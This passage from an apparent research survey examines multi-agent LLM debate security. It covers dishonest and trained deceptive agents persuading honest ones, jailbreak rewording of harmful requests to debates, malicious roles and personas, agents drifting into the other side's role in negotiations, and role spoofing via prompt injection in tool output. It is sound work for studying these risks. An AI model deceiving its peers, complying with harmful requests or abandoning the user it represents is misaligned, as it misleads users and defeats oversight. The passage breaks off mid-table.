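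In the main experiment, two agents running on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B worked on 262 hard mathematics problems with a third agent. The third agent was another copy of Llama, an honest agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, or a dishonest gpt-oss agent. The dishonest agent had instructions to commit to a plausible wrong answer, support it with a brief argument and skip any checking. The researchers ran each debate three times, with an opening answer and four revisions.

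They concentrated on the first revision, when the other agents' opening answers are the only new information. Their main measure is the harmful-revision rate:

harmful-revision rate = revisions that end in a wrong answer / all revisions

A revision here means that an honest agent changes its answer. Switching from one wrong answer to another also counts as harmful. The following results cover only the Llama agents.

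| Third agent | Agents that changed their answer | Harmful-revision rate | Harmful revisions as a share of all responses | Accuracy in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Llama | 12% | 89% | 11% | 42% |
| Honest gpt-oss | 42% | 35% | 15% | 71% |
| Dishonest gpt-oss | 44% | 90% | 40% | 22% |

Copies of Llama rarely changed their answers, and when they did, they usually ended up wrong. The honest outsider prompted many more revisions, most of them corrections. The dishonest one prompted just as many, but nine out of ten ended in a wrong answer.

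Harmful revisions were more than three times as common with a dishonest outsider as in a group of three Llamas, and final accuracy was 20 points lower. The harmful-revision rate was nearly the same, at 90% with the outsider and 89% with a third Llama, but it does not account for how often agents revise. Nilayam and colleagues rely on this rate when they put the penalty at 0.9 points and attribute most of the damage to the loss of the benefit that an honest outsider would have brought. The group of three Llamas also serves as a control, which a simple before-and-after test lacks. Its accuracy fell only from 44% to 42% during the debate.

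The effects were smaller for other honest agents. When GPT-4.1 agents worked on the same problems, the harmful-revision rate was 74% among themselves, 59% with an honest gpt-oss and 76% with a dishonest one. Final accuracy was 75%, 81% and 74.5% respectively. On easier school mathematics, very small Llama models had a harmful-revision rate of 84% among themselves, 75% with an honest model from Google's Gemma family and 87% with a dishonest one. Final accuracy was 40%, 44% and 33% respectively.

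An operator may not know whether an outsider is honest. Nilayam and colleagues therefore calculate how likely dishonesty must be before adding one does more harm than good:

break-even probability = benefit of an honest outsider / (benefit of an honest outsider + penalty of a dishonest one)

The harmful-revision rate gives thresholds of 98% for Llama on hard mathematics, 88% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for the small models. These thresholds depend heavily on the choice of measure, so the high values don't establish that outsiders are safe. The same formula applied to final accuracy gives about 59% for Llama, 96% for GPT-4.1 and 34% for the small models. The formula assumes that losing a right answer is exactly as bad as gaining one is good. Where a new mistake is worse than a missed correction, the thresholds are lower.

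### Right answers lost during a debate

An honest outsider can also help a group that already contains a liar. Nilayam and colleagues tested this with a dishonest copy of Llama and introduced a further measure, the flip rate:

flip rate = (|C₀| − |C_F|) / |C₀|

C₀ is the set of questions on which every honest agent starts with the right answer. C_F is the subset of C₀ on which every honest agent still has the right answer at the end. If C₀ contains 100 questions and at least one honest agent ends up wrong on 31 of them, the flip rate is 31%.

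| Group working on hard mathematics | Harmful-revision rate | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three honest Llamas | 89% | 14% |
| Two honest Llamas and a dishonest Llama | 87% | 31% |
| One honest Llama, a dishonest Llama and an honest gpt-oss | 44% | 6% |

The dishonest Llama more than doubled the flip rate but barely changed the harmful-revision rate. Most revisions by Llama agents were already harmful without the adversary, so the harmful-revision rate had little room to rise. The flip rate shows the damage because it tracks whether right answers have become wrong by the end of the debate.

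However, the flip rate excludes every question that an honest agent first answered wrong. It therefore does not show whether an adversary keeps agents from correcting their mistakes, or whether an outsider helps to correct them. The harmful-revision rate covers changes in both directions, but only among agents that change their answers, so neither measure can replace the other.

The results for GPT-4.1 show that overall accuracy can hide an adversary's influence. The total number of correct final answers was the same with and without a dishonest copy of GPT-4.1, but 78 answers were right only without it and another 78 only with it. The adversary blocked a correction in some debates, while in others its presence seems to have stopped honest agents from abandoning a right answer during debate.

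The fall in the flip rate from 31% to 6% overstates how well the Llama agents were protected, because the honest answers include those of the outsider, gpt-oss. That model appears to be much stronger than Llama on these problems and may simply have kept its own correct answers.

The remaining Llama was still partly protected. A question counts as lost if either honest agent ends up wrong, so this Llama lost at most 6% of the questions. In the group with two honest Llamas, the two must have lost an average of at least 15% each for the combined figure to reach 31%. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups initially answered different questions correctly.

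The outsider may have helped because it was better at mathematics, rather than because it came from another model family. A test on science problems offers some evidence that the model family also mattered. In that test, a dishonest copy of GPT-4.1 raised the flip rate from 0.4% to 7.3%, and replacing an honest GPT-4.1 agent with gpt-oss lowered it to 2.6%. Accuracy after the first revision was 70% with gpt-oss and 69% without it, so a large difference in ability seems unlikely.

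### Whether the argument matters

Nilayam and colleagues also varied what the liar wrote in debates among GPT-4.1 agents. The flip rate was 7.5% when the liar gave a bare wrong answer, 5.4% when it asserted the answer confidently, 5.8% when it added a brief justification and 10.0% when it wrote out an elaborate false derivation. Neither the flip rate nor the harmful-revision rate showed a steady trend. The researchers conclude that having a committed wrong peer in the debate mattered more than the quality of that peer's argument.

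This test was unlikely to show a large difference. A dishonest copy of GPT-4.1 had raised the flip rate on these problems only from 8.7% to 9.1%, so there was little effect for a better argument to strengthen. The researchers acknowledge that the agents could also check the false answers by doing the mathematics themselves.

Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, reached a very different result by training the adversary. Earlier researchers had trained language models to persuade a single listener, but this adversary, which the paper calls an insider, learned to persuade a group. It debated with three honest agents running on Qwen3.5-9B, a model more than twice the size of its own. The honest agents submitted their final answers after three rounds. The researchers used 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and ran each debate three times.

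The researchers trained a separate model on records of past debates until it could imitate the honest agents' messages and answers. They then trained the insider against this simulation, rewarding it when the simulated majority chose the insider's wrong answer. In the real debates, the insider drafted several messages and used the simulation to predict which one would persuade the most agents. The researchers also trained it further on messages from debates with the real agents.

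An attacker who practices on a simulation needs fewer live debates. Ju and colleagues estimate that their method requires about 3,000 recorded debates and 3,000 live ones. The strongest earlier attack, from Bozdag and colleagues, used about 52,000 live episodes.

This study measures accuracy using only the honest agents' answers, so the dishonest agent's own answers don't affect the figures. Without an attack, 69% of the honest agents' answers were correct. The new insider attack reduced this to 25%, compared with 43% for the strongest earlier attack. Selecting the best of several arguments was much less effective. The researchers' versions of the attacks by Amayuelas and colleagues and Kraidia and colleagues left accuracy at 58% and 56%, respectively.

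Most of the attack's improvement came from training. An untrained insider told to defend its wrong answer reduced accuracy only to 61%. When it used the simulation to choose its messages, accuracy fell to 55%. Training without this planning lowered accuracy to 32%, and combining the two lowered it to 25%. The insider had the same place in the debate and defended the same wrong answers in all four cases, so the difference must come from what it wrote.

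The insider could even persuade agents to accept simple falsehoods. In one debate, an honest agent correctly answered that 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 10, but agreed that the sum was 12 after reading the insider's message. A monitoring model that read the finished debates also identified this insider less often than it identified earlier attackers.

The new insider's advantage over the strongest earlier attack depends partly on the questions. The new insider had trained on other questions from MMLU-Pro, while Bozdag and colleagues had trained theirs on TruthfulQA. On 50 TruthfulQA questions that neither had seen, the two attacks were about equally effective. The earlier attack left accuracy at 29% with a single message per turn, and the new one left it at 26%. On medical questions, which neither had trained on, the new insider again did better when both used the simulation to plan their messages.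 It left accuracy at 34%, compared with 45% for the earlier attack.

### Transfer to other questions, models and networks

The insider remained effective on four sets of questions that it had not encountered in training. The table gives the honest agents' accuracy.

| Questions | Without an attack | With the insider |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 74% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science | 58% | 20% |
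| Logical reasoning | 75% | 22% |
| Medical licensing | 84% | 34% |

Rewording the honest agents' instructions gave them little protection. The insider reduced accuracy by 39 and 41 points under two new wordings, compared with 43.5 points under the original.

Ju and colleagues used a game, rather than debate, to test attacks on honest agents running on other models. In the game, three honest agents start at random whole numbers from 0 to 20 and try to gather at the same number within ten rounds. No number is the right answer, and the insider wins if the honest agents fail to agree. A separate insider, trained for this game, reduced the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B agents from 46% to 14%.

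The trained insider was the strongest attacker against four of six other models. It reduced agreement among Qwen2.5-32B agents from 96% to 21%, and among Llama-3.1-8B agents from 77% to 27%. Against Qwen2.5-14B, a simpler attacker that relied on instructions did slightly better.

Practising on the simulation did not make the insider more effective against Gemma-3-12B. The honest agents agreed in 94% of games without an attack and in 75% with an insider, whether or not it had practised. The other attackers had similarly weak effects. A model's ability to reach agreement did not predict its resistance, since several models that usually agreed without an attack performed much worse than Gemma with an insider present.

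More time was often not enough for the honest agents to reach agreement in this game either. In groups with four to eight honest agents, 62% to 66% of games with an insider still had no agreement after 50 rounds, compared with 36% to 48% of games without one.

The insider's position mattered much as expected from the Friedkin-Johnsen model. With five honest agents and 20 rounds, the insider reduced agreement from 38% to 18% when all agents could communicate with each other, and from 24% to 2% when it was the hub of a star. The honest agents in the star could communicate only through the insider, which helps explain why both of the star's figures are low.

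An insider at a leaf failed when a stubborn honest agent occupied the hub, and agreement rose from 80% to 88%. The insider also failed at the end of a line, where it could reach only one other agent, but groups arranged in a line almost never agreed even without an insider. Ju and colleagues trained the insider in a fully connected group and did not retrain it for these positions, so an attacker trained for them might do better.

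The honest group in the main debate test was unusually easy to mislead because one of its three members had instructions to be "extremely suggestible" and to prefer the answers that other agents argued for. This agent's own errors cannot account for the whole drop in accuracy. If it began with average accuracy and lost every right answer, the group's average would fall by only 23 points, about half of the observed drop. But once it had accepted a wrong answer, its messages may have helped persuade the two neutral agents.

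The insider also knew more than many attackers would. It had the honest agents' system prompts and records of earlier debates from the same system. Another test in the number game suggests that an attacker could do without the prompts, because a simulation can learn how agents behave from their past messages. The simulation without the prompts predicted poorly in the first round, but afterwards it was nearly as accurate as the one that had them.

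Ju and colleagues tested only one insider at a time and did not include judges, groups of different models or agents with tools. Adversarial training, in which honest agents learn from recorded attacks, removed most of the insider's effect, but the researchers did not retrain the insider against this or any other defence.

All the models named in these experiments were much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. The results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 suggest that a debater simply instructed to lie has more trouble misleading more capable agents, but neither model was tested against an insider trained to deceive.

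The length of the honest agents' reasoning may also matter. In the main test by Ju and colleagues, each response contained only one to three sentences of argument. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, hold on to their initial beliefs much more firmly. They also became far more persuasive when other agents could read their reasoning, which could also help a dishonest debater.

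## Experiments with harmful requests put to debating agents

An outside user can attack a debate by asking for something harmful, without controlling any of its agents. Each agent can refuse, comply or react to what the others have written. If one agent complies, the others may object, or they may treat its answer as a draft to improve.

Qi and colleagues tested this in April 2025 on the modified versions of Multi-Persona, Exchange of Thoughts, ChatEval and AgentVerse described earlier. The debates lasted up to three rounds, and the agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo or DeepSeek-V3. The requests came from part of HarmBench, a public collection of explicitly harmful instructions, and from Do Not Answer, a public collection of questions that a responsible model should decline. For comparison, the researchers gave the same requests to a single agent whose only standing instruction was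 to be a helpful assistant.

### Three scores for harm

GPT-4o graded the messages from 1 to 5 against OpenAI's usage policies. A refusal scored 1, and a cautious reply with only general information scored 2. A reply that complied with the request without proper warnings scored 3, one that included clearly prohibited content scored 4, and one that did exactly what the user asked scored 5.

The researchers calculated three scores from these grades:

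- The worst-message score is the highest grade of any message in the debate.
- The final-answer score is the grade of the answer that the system returns.
- The carry-over rate covers only debates whose worst message gets at least 3. It is the share of those debates whose final answer also gets at least 3.

The first two scores can differ widely. In one published transcript, a user asked for software that secretly records what someone types. The angel and the devil each outlined how such a program could work, but the judge ruled that nobody should write it. The worst message in this debate was much more harmful than the final answer. Users get the outlines only if they can read the discussion.

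The carry-over rate doesn't prove that harm spread from one agent to another, because the agent that writes the final answer may have complied on its own. In Exchange of Thoughts, for example, Ben's last message is also the final answer, so a debate in which only that message is harmful counts as carry-over.

### Plain and reworded requests

Qi and colleagues tested each request in its plain form and in a rewording designed for debates. The rewording combines a fictional frame, pressure on each role to give more detail, a progression from the general to the specific, and ornate language that disguises the request. They tested these four techniques only in combination, so the results do not show which of them matter.

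The table gives averages over the four models and both collections, first for plain requests and then for reworded ones.

| System | Worst message | Final answer | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent (one reply) | 1.22 → 2.60 | 1.22 → 2.60 | – |
| Multi-Persona | 3.43 → 4.57 | 2.20 → 3.73 | 49% → 88% |
| Exchange of Thoughts | 2.66 → 4.08 | 1.59 → 2.78 | 35% → 72% |
| ChatEval | 2.44 → 4.39 | 1.61 → 3.05 | 36% → 80% |
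| AgentVerse | 3.40 → 4.35 | 2.62 → 3.45 | 65% → 88% |

The researchers also ran the final answers through a classifier that detects successful jailbreaks. After rewording, the attack success rate reached 70% to 80% in some setups. With GPT-4o and GPT-4, it was mostly between 30% and 40%.

The paper's abstract misstates the size of the effect when it says that the rewording increased average harmfulness "from 28.14% to 80.34%". These figures are the smallest and largest relative increases in the worst-message score. AgentVerse's score rose by 28%, from 3.40 to 4.35, and ChatEval's rose by 80%, from 2.44 to 4.39. The abstract of *Jailbreak Attacks on Multi-Agent Debate via Structured Prompt Rewriting*, a 2026 journal article that reports the same experiments, correctly gives an increase "by 28.14% to 80.34%".

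The rewording was not clearly more effective against debates than against a single agent, even though it was designed for debates. The single agent's score rose by 1.38 points, while the debates' final-answer scores rose by between 0.84 points for AgentVerse and 1.53 for Multi-Persona. In percentage terms, the single agent's score rose by 113%, more than for any debate, but percentages are misleading on a scale that starts at 1 because a small increase from a low score looks large.

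### The highest of many grades

Qi and colleagues conclude that debate is inherently more fragile than a single agent. As evidence, they compare the single agent's score of 1.22 on plain requests with debate's worst-message scores of 2.44 to 3.43. The single agent's score is based on one reply, while a worst-message score is the highest grade among several messages, or nine messages when three agents debate for three rounds. The highest grade tends to rise with the number of messages even if debate doesn't affect the agents. If each message independently had a 10% chance of being harmful, at least one of nine would be harmful 61% of the time.

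Repeated attempts raise the chance of an unsafe reply by less than they would if the replies were independent, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with three small models that answered HarmBench requests without debate. On average, 43% of the replies were unsafe. When each model answered three times, at least one of its replies was unsafe for 53% of the requests, and with five replies this rose to 54%.

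A fairer test would give the single agent as many attempts as the debate has messages and use the highest grade for both. Qi and colleagues did not run that test, but their final-answer scores allow a comparison of one answer from the debate with one from the single agent.

### Comparing only the final answers

On plain requests, the debates' final answers were still more harmful than the single agent's in all 32 combinations of design, model and collection. The average difference was about 0.4 points for Exchange of Thoughts and ChatEval, 1.0 for Multi-Persona and 1.4 for AgentVerse.

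On the HarmBench requests, however, the single agent averaged 1.03, almost the lowest possible score, so debate had practically no room to improve on it.

The debates' disadvantage on reworded requests depends heavily on the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Alone, that model resisted the rewording almost completely, scoring 1.01 on HarmBench, but its debates scored between 3.13 and 4.58. Without GPT-3.5-Turbo, the averages for reworded requests are as follows.

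| System | Final answer, other three models |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 3.01 |
| Exchange of Thoughts | 2.72 |
| ChatEval | 3.04 |
| AgentVerse | 3.42 |
| Multi-Persona | 3.63 |

Exchange of Thoughts was somewhat safer than the single agent on these three models, and ChatEval was about equal. In 8 of the 32 combinations, the single agent gave the more harmful answer. For example, the single agent scored 3.46 with GPT-4o on Do Not Answer, compared with 2.65 for Exchange of Thoughts.

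GPT-3.5-Turbo is also an exception to the paper's conclusion that models which are less safe alone produce less safe debates. On the reworded HarmBench requests, it was the safest of the four models when used alone but had the highest final-answer score in Multi-Persona.

The grading adds further uncertainty. GPT-4o graded debates among its own copies as well as those of other models. For requests reworded to include a story, it compared the reply with the reworded version, so an agent that merely played along with the story may have received a high grade for following instructions. The researchers averaged five grades for each result, which reduces random variation but not a consistent bias.

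### Roles or interaction

Qi and colleagues argue that role-play undermines each agent's training to refuse, because most agents were already more harmful in the first round than the single agent. They attribute further harm to the interaction between agents, because the highest grade in each round usually rose as the debate went on. For reworded HarmBench requests to GPT-4o agents in Multi-Persona, the highest grade rose from about 2.2 in the first round to 3.2 in the last.

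The first round already includes some interaction, so it does not isolate the effect of roles. In Multi-Persona, the devil reads the angel's message and the judge reads both before the round ends. ChatEval's agents also speak in turn.

Besides assigning characters, the system prompts give instructions that make sense for ordinary questions but can make a refusal look like a bad answer. Multi-Persona's judge must never refuse, and its angel must present sensitive topics as fiction or ethical reflection. AgentVerse's critics must look for gaps in the first draft even if it seems reasonable, and its evaluator checks whether an answer addresses the question directly.

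This may explain why Multi-Persona and AgentVerse gave the most harmful final answers to plain requests. AgentVerse usually finished after a single round, so a long discussion cannot explain its high scores.

The increase from round to round may come from how the researchers calculated the averages. Debates could end early, and the scores for the second and third rounds include only debates that continued. Exchange of Thoughts stops when Kitty and Peter write nearly identical answers, which is likely when both refuse. Suppose six out of ten debates end after one round of refusals with a grade of 1, while the other four have a highest grade of 3 in every round. The average is then 1.8 in the first round and 3 in the second, although no debate has become more harmful.

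Early stopping can remove a large share of the safe messages. Asad and colleagues found that ending a debate as soon as all its agents gave safe replies would have eliminated 1,686 of 3,600 messages.

Even a real increase might have little to do with debate, since a single assistant can become less safe during a long conversation. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe replies fell from nearly 100% in the opening turns to about 45% by the eleventh level of the conversation. A simulated user kept pressing the assistant, and no other agents debated the requests.

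To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the roles and the interaction independently. They could compare four setups:

- single agents with plain instructions;
- single agents with the instructions for each role;
- a group with plain instructions whose members read one another's messages;
- the full debate with roles.

Every debate would have to run for the same number of rounds, and the single agents would have to write as many messages as the debaters. Instructions such as "never refuse" would have to be tested separately from the role, because a developer could remove them and keep the role.

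In *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison for a different danger. Some of the web passages given to the agents contained hazardous advice, though the user's question was not an attack. After the debate, an arbiter read the discussion and the passages and decided what to recommend. The researchers kept the question and the full set of passages fixed and varied which agents received which passages and how they argued.

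With a DeepSeek model, neither a single agent nor the arbiter of a neutral five-agent debate ever adopted the hazardous advice. When three of the five agents argued for the advice, the arbiter adopted it in all 100 cases. In groups of three, the arbiter adopted it in 68 cases when a majority argued for it. One agent arguing for the advice among five of equal status had no effect, but giving a senior professional title to an agent that argued for it raised the adoption rate to 86%.

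In this experiment, assigning agents to argue for the dangerous side caused harm, but interaction alone did not. The result does not transfer directly to jailbreaks, because Qi and colleagues told no agent to argue for harm, and their critic agents only demanded more precise answers.

Mao and colleagues also varied the number of rounds in debates with an unsafe majority. The arbiter ignored safety warnings in 72% of cases after one round and 82% after two. Debates that ended early cannot explain this rise, because each figure covers a fixed number of rounds. The figure reached 95% after three rounds, but this last increase is unreliable because 76% of the arbiter's replies were then in an unusable format.

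### Debates that made replies safer

Asad and colleagues found that debate can also make models safer when users send harmful requests. They had Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini debate HarmBench requests for three rounds. LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, judged every message.

| Procedure | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| One reply from each model | 38.7% |
| Each model revises its own reply | 32.9% |
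| Debate among equals | 28.8% |
| Debate with a supporter and an opponent | 24.9% |
| Debate with an agent that asks critical questions | 21.0% |

The comparison between self-revision and debate among equals is the most useful here because it shows what the other agents add when every model has several chances to reconsider. The averages include the first round, before the models had read any other replies, so the later rounds were probably safer than these averages.

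The improvement varied by model. Mistral, the least safe of the three, gave unsafe replies 58.5% of the time alone and 37.2% in a debate among equals. Llama, the safest, only went from 21.9% to 21.3%, and its rate was lower, at 19.1%, when it revised its own replies. In a second group of three models, adding a supporter and an opponent raised the overall rate of unsafe replies slightly, from 34.7% to 36.4%.

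These results may differ from those of Qi and colleagues because the models started from different levels of safety. The small models gave many unsafe replies alone, which left room to improve, whereas the single agents in the earlier study refused nearly all plain HarmBench requests. The discussions also had different purposes, since *RedDebate* is designed to make agents examine the safety of one another's replies, while several roles in the earlier study push for a more complete answer. Asad and colleagues also mixed different models in each debate, so an unsafe model could learn from a safer one.

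Debate still sometimes led Llama and Phi to move from short, cautious replies to unsafe ones. This happened most often in debates with a supporter and an opponent, even though that design lowered the overall rate in the first group.

In a smaller test by Liu and colleagues, five GPT-4o agents without personas were also slightly safer than one, with an amplification factor of 0.88. This figure is based on very few successful attacks.

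### Evidence from newer models

Qi and colleagues tested four models from March 2025 or earlier, which are far less capable than those of late 2026. The 2026 journal article uses the same four, so it does not show whether the results hold for newer models.

Asad and colleagues also tested a group of three much larger models from 2025: Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models gave fewer unsafe replies at the start, and their replies became safer from round to round. In another test, OpenAI's gpt-oss avoided unsafe replies but rarely engaged with the other agents' arguments about harmful requests.

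*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) introduces a broader set of 2,400 debate questions, 800 of which concern safety and refusal. These 800 include direct harmful requests and matched pairs of safe and unsafe requests. The pairs let researchers check whether agents that refuse more harmful requests in a debate also refuse more harmless ones. Qi and colleagues used only harmful requests, so their scores don't measure refusals of harmless ones.

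*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, but in teams that use tools to carry out tasks rather than debate. A malicious user gave the same harmful tasks to a single agent or to a team. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the harmful coding tasks, however the researchers arranged the team. Qwen3-VL completed 9% of the browser tasks when working alone and 40% when a coordinator divided the work between two specialists.

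Hagag and colleagues attribute such increases to splitting the task among specialist agents, each of which sees only one harmless-looking step and so has little reason to refuse. This explanation does not apply to an ordinary debate, where every agent receives the whole request.

Their peer-to-peer teams are more like a debate, since each member sees the full goal and no coordinator controls the others. With GPT-4o, these teams completed 7% of the harmful browser tasks, compared with 10% for a single agent. On coding tasks, the teams completed 21% and the single agent 9%. There were only 44 desktop tasks, of which the teams completed six (14%) and the single agent two (5%).

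Hagag and colleagues also checked their automated grades by hand. They corrected 15 scoring errors, then examined a tenth of the remaining records and disagreed with 7% of those grades. Errors at that rate could easily hide or create a difference as small as the one on the browser tasks. Qi and colleagues report no such check of GPT-4o's grades.

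## Experiments that change the agents' roles

Researchers can rewrite an agent's role while keeping the model, the task and the order of messages the same. Qi and colleagues found that, in the first round, most agents with roles were already more harmful than a single agent, but their setup could not isolate the effect of the roles. Other researchers have changed roles deliberately, or studied what happens when an agent loses its role or mistakes another agent's role.

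### Malicious roles

Early experiments gave agents openly malicious roles. In *Evil Geniuses*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2023) attacked three systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In the smallest, *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023), an AI "user" gives instructions and an AI "assistant" carries them out. The other two, MetaGPT and ChatDev, imitate software companies with managers and engineers. The agents in these systems divide up work instead of debating, but like debating agents, they get their roles from system prompts and read one another's messages. The attack requires editing those prompts, which an ordinary outside user cannot do.

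Tian and colleagues used a separate group of agents to write the malicious roles. A writer drafted a role, a reviewer checked that it still suited the agent's original job, and a tester tried it on a harmful question. Against ChatDev, this procedure avoided a refusal in 93% of cases, compared with 76% without the reviewer. A malicious role therefore seems to work better if the agent can still do its original job.

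The absence of a refusal is a weak measure of success, because a reply can contain no refusal and still be useless. Only 28% of the replies in this test described the harmful behaviour in full. When the researchers rewrote the description of the whole company instead of the agents' individual roles, 97% of the replies contained no refusal and 43% were fully harmful.

In another test, the share of fully harmful replies rose from 15% for GPT-3.5 alone to 29% for CAMEL's two agents and 40% for ChatDev's seven. Tian and colleagues attribute this to a domino effect, in which one compromised agent leads the others to comply. But the systems differ in much more than the number of agents, and a group had ten steps to produce a harmful reply, compared with five for a single agent.

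*PsySafe* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave agents malicious personalities while leaving their jobs unchanged. The descriptions of these "dark traits" reversed six moral principles from psychology. In the AutoGen system, a planner and an assistant talked for three rounds. The researchers placed the attack text in the user's message, the agents' system prompts or both. GPT-3.5 played the agents and judged which messages were dangerous.

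| Location of the attack text | Ordinary tasks with any dangerous message | Ordinary tasks with both agents dangerous in round three | Harmful tasks with any dangerous message | Harmful tasks with both agents dangerous in round three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 100% | 15% | 74% | 3% |
| System prompts | 100% | 22% | 91% | 3% |
| Both | 100% | 45% | 98% | 22% |

The personality description was essential to the attack. With only that description removed, the combined attack produced dangerous messages in only 3% of ordinary tasks and 38% of harmful ones. A filter that checks only user requests would miss a malicious personality in the system prompt, because the agent can give dangerous advice in response to a harmless request.

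The two agents were both dangerous less often on harmful tasks than on ordinary ones. Under the combined attack, the share of harmful tasks on which both were dangerous fell from 38% in the first round to 22% in the third. Zhang and colleagues suggest that harmful text accumulates in the conversation until it triggers the models' safety training.

They also gave the agents a personality questionnaire and proposed using the scores as a warning sign. The scores did not reliably distinguish safer models from more dangerous ones. Under attack, GPT-4 Turbo and an older version of GPT-4 both scored about 99 out of 108. But on ordinary tasks, GPT-4 Turbo never produced a round in which both agents were dangerous, while the older version did so in the last round of 58% of tasks.

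These percentages are for models from 2023 and early 2024 and are a poor guide to current ones. Later experiments, such as those by Qi and colleagues and by Mao and colleagues, found harm from roles that sound much more legitimate.

### Authority between agents

An agent's rank may affect how much damage it can do. Tian and colleagues gave a malicious role to one ChatDev agent at a time.

| Agent with the malicious role | Replies without a refusal | Fully harmful replies |
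|---|---|---|
| Chief product officer | 81% | 21% |
| Chief executive | 75% | 17% |
| Chief technology officer | 68% | 18% |
| Programmer | 7% | 1% |
| Reviewer | 0% | 0% |

Tian and colleagues conclude that an agent's influence grows with its rank, because senior agents give directions and junior agents carry them out. However, ChatDev runs its stages in a fixed order, and an attack on a late stage has little effect if earlier stages have already refused the request. When the researchers attacked whole stages instead of single agents, 90% of attacks on design and 74% of attacks on coding avoided a refusal, but no attacks on testing or documentation did.

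The order of work could therefore explain much of the difference between managers and programmers. To separate the effect of order from that of job title, researchers would have to vary one while keeping the other fixed. Mao and colleagues found that a senior professional title made hazardous advice more persuasive, which suggests that authority matters, although their agents were debating, not giving one another instructions.

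### Role drift

An agent can also lose its role when no one is attacking it. This is called role drift, and it includes forgetting an assigned identity and taking over a partner's role.

Li and colleagues observed what they call role flipping while generating conversations between pairs of GPT-3.5 agents in CAMEL. The agent playing the assistant suddenly started giving instructions, and the agent playing the user followed them. The researchers told both agents never to flip roles and made the software end a conversation as soon as the assistant gave an instruction.

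*Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 agents in groups of five lost their assigned identities. Each agent represented a country in a discussion of international politics. The researchers asked each agent privately for its opinion before and after the discussion, and searched the messages for agents that introduced themselves as representatives of the wrong country.

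This happened about once in 200 messages when the agents were told to collaborate, but about once in 5,500 when they were told to debate and defend their views. Debating agents were also less likely to end with an opinion that nobody had expressed before (1.1% of final opinions, compared with 1.6% for collaborating agents). The paper's abstract states that debate instructions make agents less constant, but these two results suggest the opposite.

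The search for wrong introductions probably missed many cases, because an agent can argue from another country's point of view without naming it. Changes of opinion were far more common. Even when all five agents agreed from the start of a debate, 15% of them gave a different answer afterwards. However, a changed opinion is not necessarily role drift, since a national representative may have been persuaded.

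Negotiations make drift easier to recognise because the two sides want different things. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had a customer's agent negotiate with a seller's agent over a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies. Each agent had private goals and tools and saw only the other's messages. The researchers counted a conversation as echoing when one agent adopted the other's language, point of view or aims. They used GPT-4o to classify the conversations, and its labels matched those of human reviewers in 91% of a sample of 150.

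Echoing rates varied by model. GPT-5 echoed in 2% to 10% of conversations, depending on the type of sale, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 64% to 73%. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply negotiations. Customers' agents echoed more often than sellers' agents, perhaps because models have more training in representing a business.

Reasoning models did only slightly better, with an average echoing rate of 33% compared with 38% for other models, and more reasoning effort made practically no difference. Explicit instructions to represent only the customer helped some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in about two thirds of conversations.

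Echoing began at the seventh or eighth turn on average. Conversations with echoing were slightly longer, at 9.6 turns compared with 8.7. A longer conversation gives an agent more chances to echo, so this difference does not show that length itself causes echoing. Many debates end after two or three rounds, so they may finish before echoing usually begins. But in the few GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 conversations with echoing, it began around the third or fourth turn.

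Drift becomes a security matter when an agent's role is to protect somebody's interests. In a hypothetical case, a traveller's agent is told to spend at most 150 euros on a room, but after several messages about the comforts of a 190-euro suite, it starts recommending the suite as if it worked for the hotel. The traveller then has no representative in the negotiation, even though nobody has hacked the agent. A seller who knew that a model drifted could prolong the conversation to cause this, although Shekkizhar and colleagues did not test such an attack.

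Ordinary performance measures may not reveal echoing. About 93% of the negotiations ended in a deal, and the researchers looked for echoing only in those. In one conversation, the customer's agent began to speak like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. A system that counts completed bookings would record this as a success. The same could happen in a debate if a critic began defending the answer it was supposed to examine, since the transcript would still end in agreement.

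Echoing fell to about 9% when the researchers made each agent state its role in a separate field with every message. They tested this only with OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, so the figure is not comparable with the overall averages, which also include the Gemini models, one of which echoed more than any other model.

### Text that passes for a user's message

In role spoofing, an attacker makes a model mistake someone else's text for a message from its user. For safety, developers train models to prioritize a user's instructions over anything in a web page or email, so an injected instruction gains authority if it appears to come from the user.

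A model receives a whole conversation as one stream of tokens, the small pieces of text it processes. Special tokens mark where each message begins, and the word after the marker names the sender, such as the user or a tool. A web page cannot produce a genuine marker, because the software splits any imitation into ordinary text tokens. A model could therefore identify the sender of any text by reading the word after the most recent marker.

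Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that models do not reliably follow this simple rule. Models also use the content of a message, since a short request sounds like a user and a block of data looks like tool output, and they respond to text that merely resembles a marker. In normal conversations, all these clues point to the same sender, so a model can perform perfectly in training while relying on clues that an attacker can fake.

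The researchers tested this with AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for studying prompt injection. They put malicious requests in a tool's output, imitating the style and formatting of a user's message. For comparison, the real user made the same requests.

| Model | Carried out for the real user | Carried out for the fake user | Fake as a share of real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 48% | 96% |
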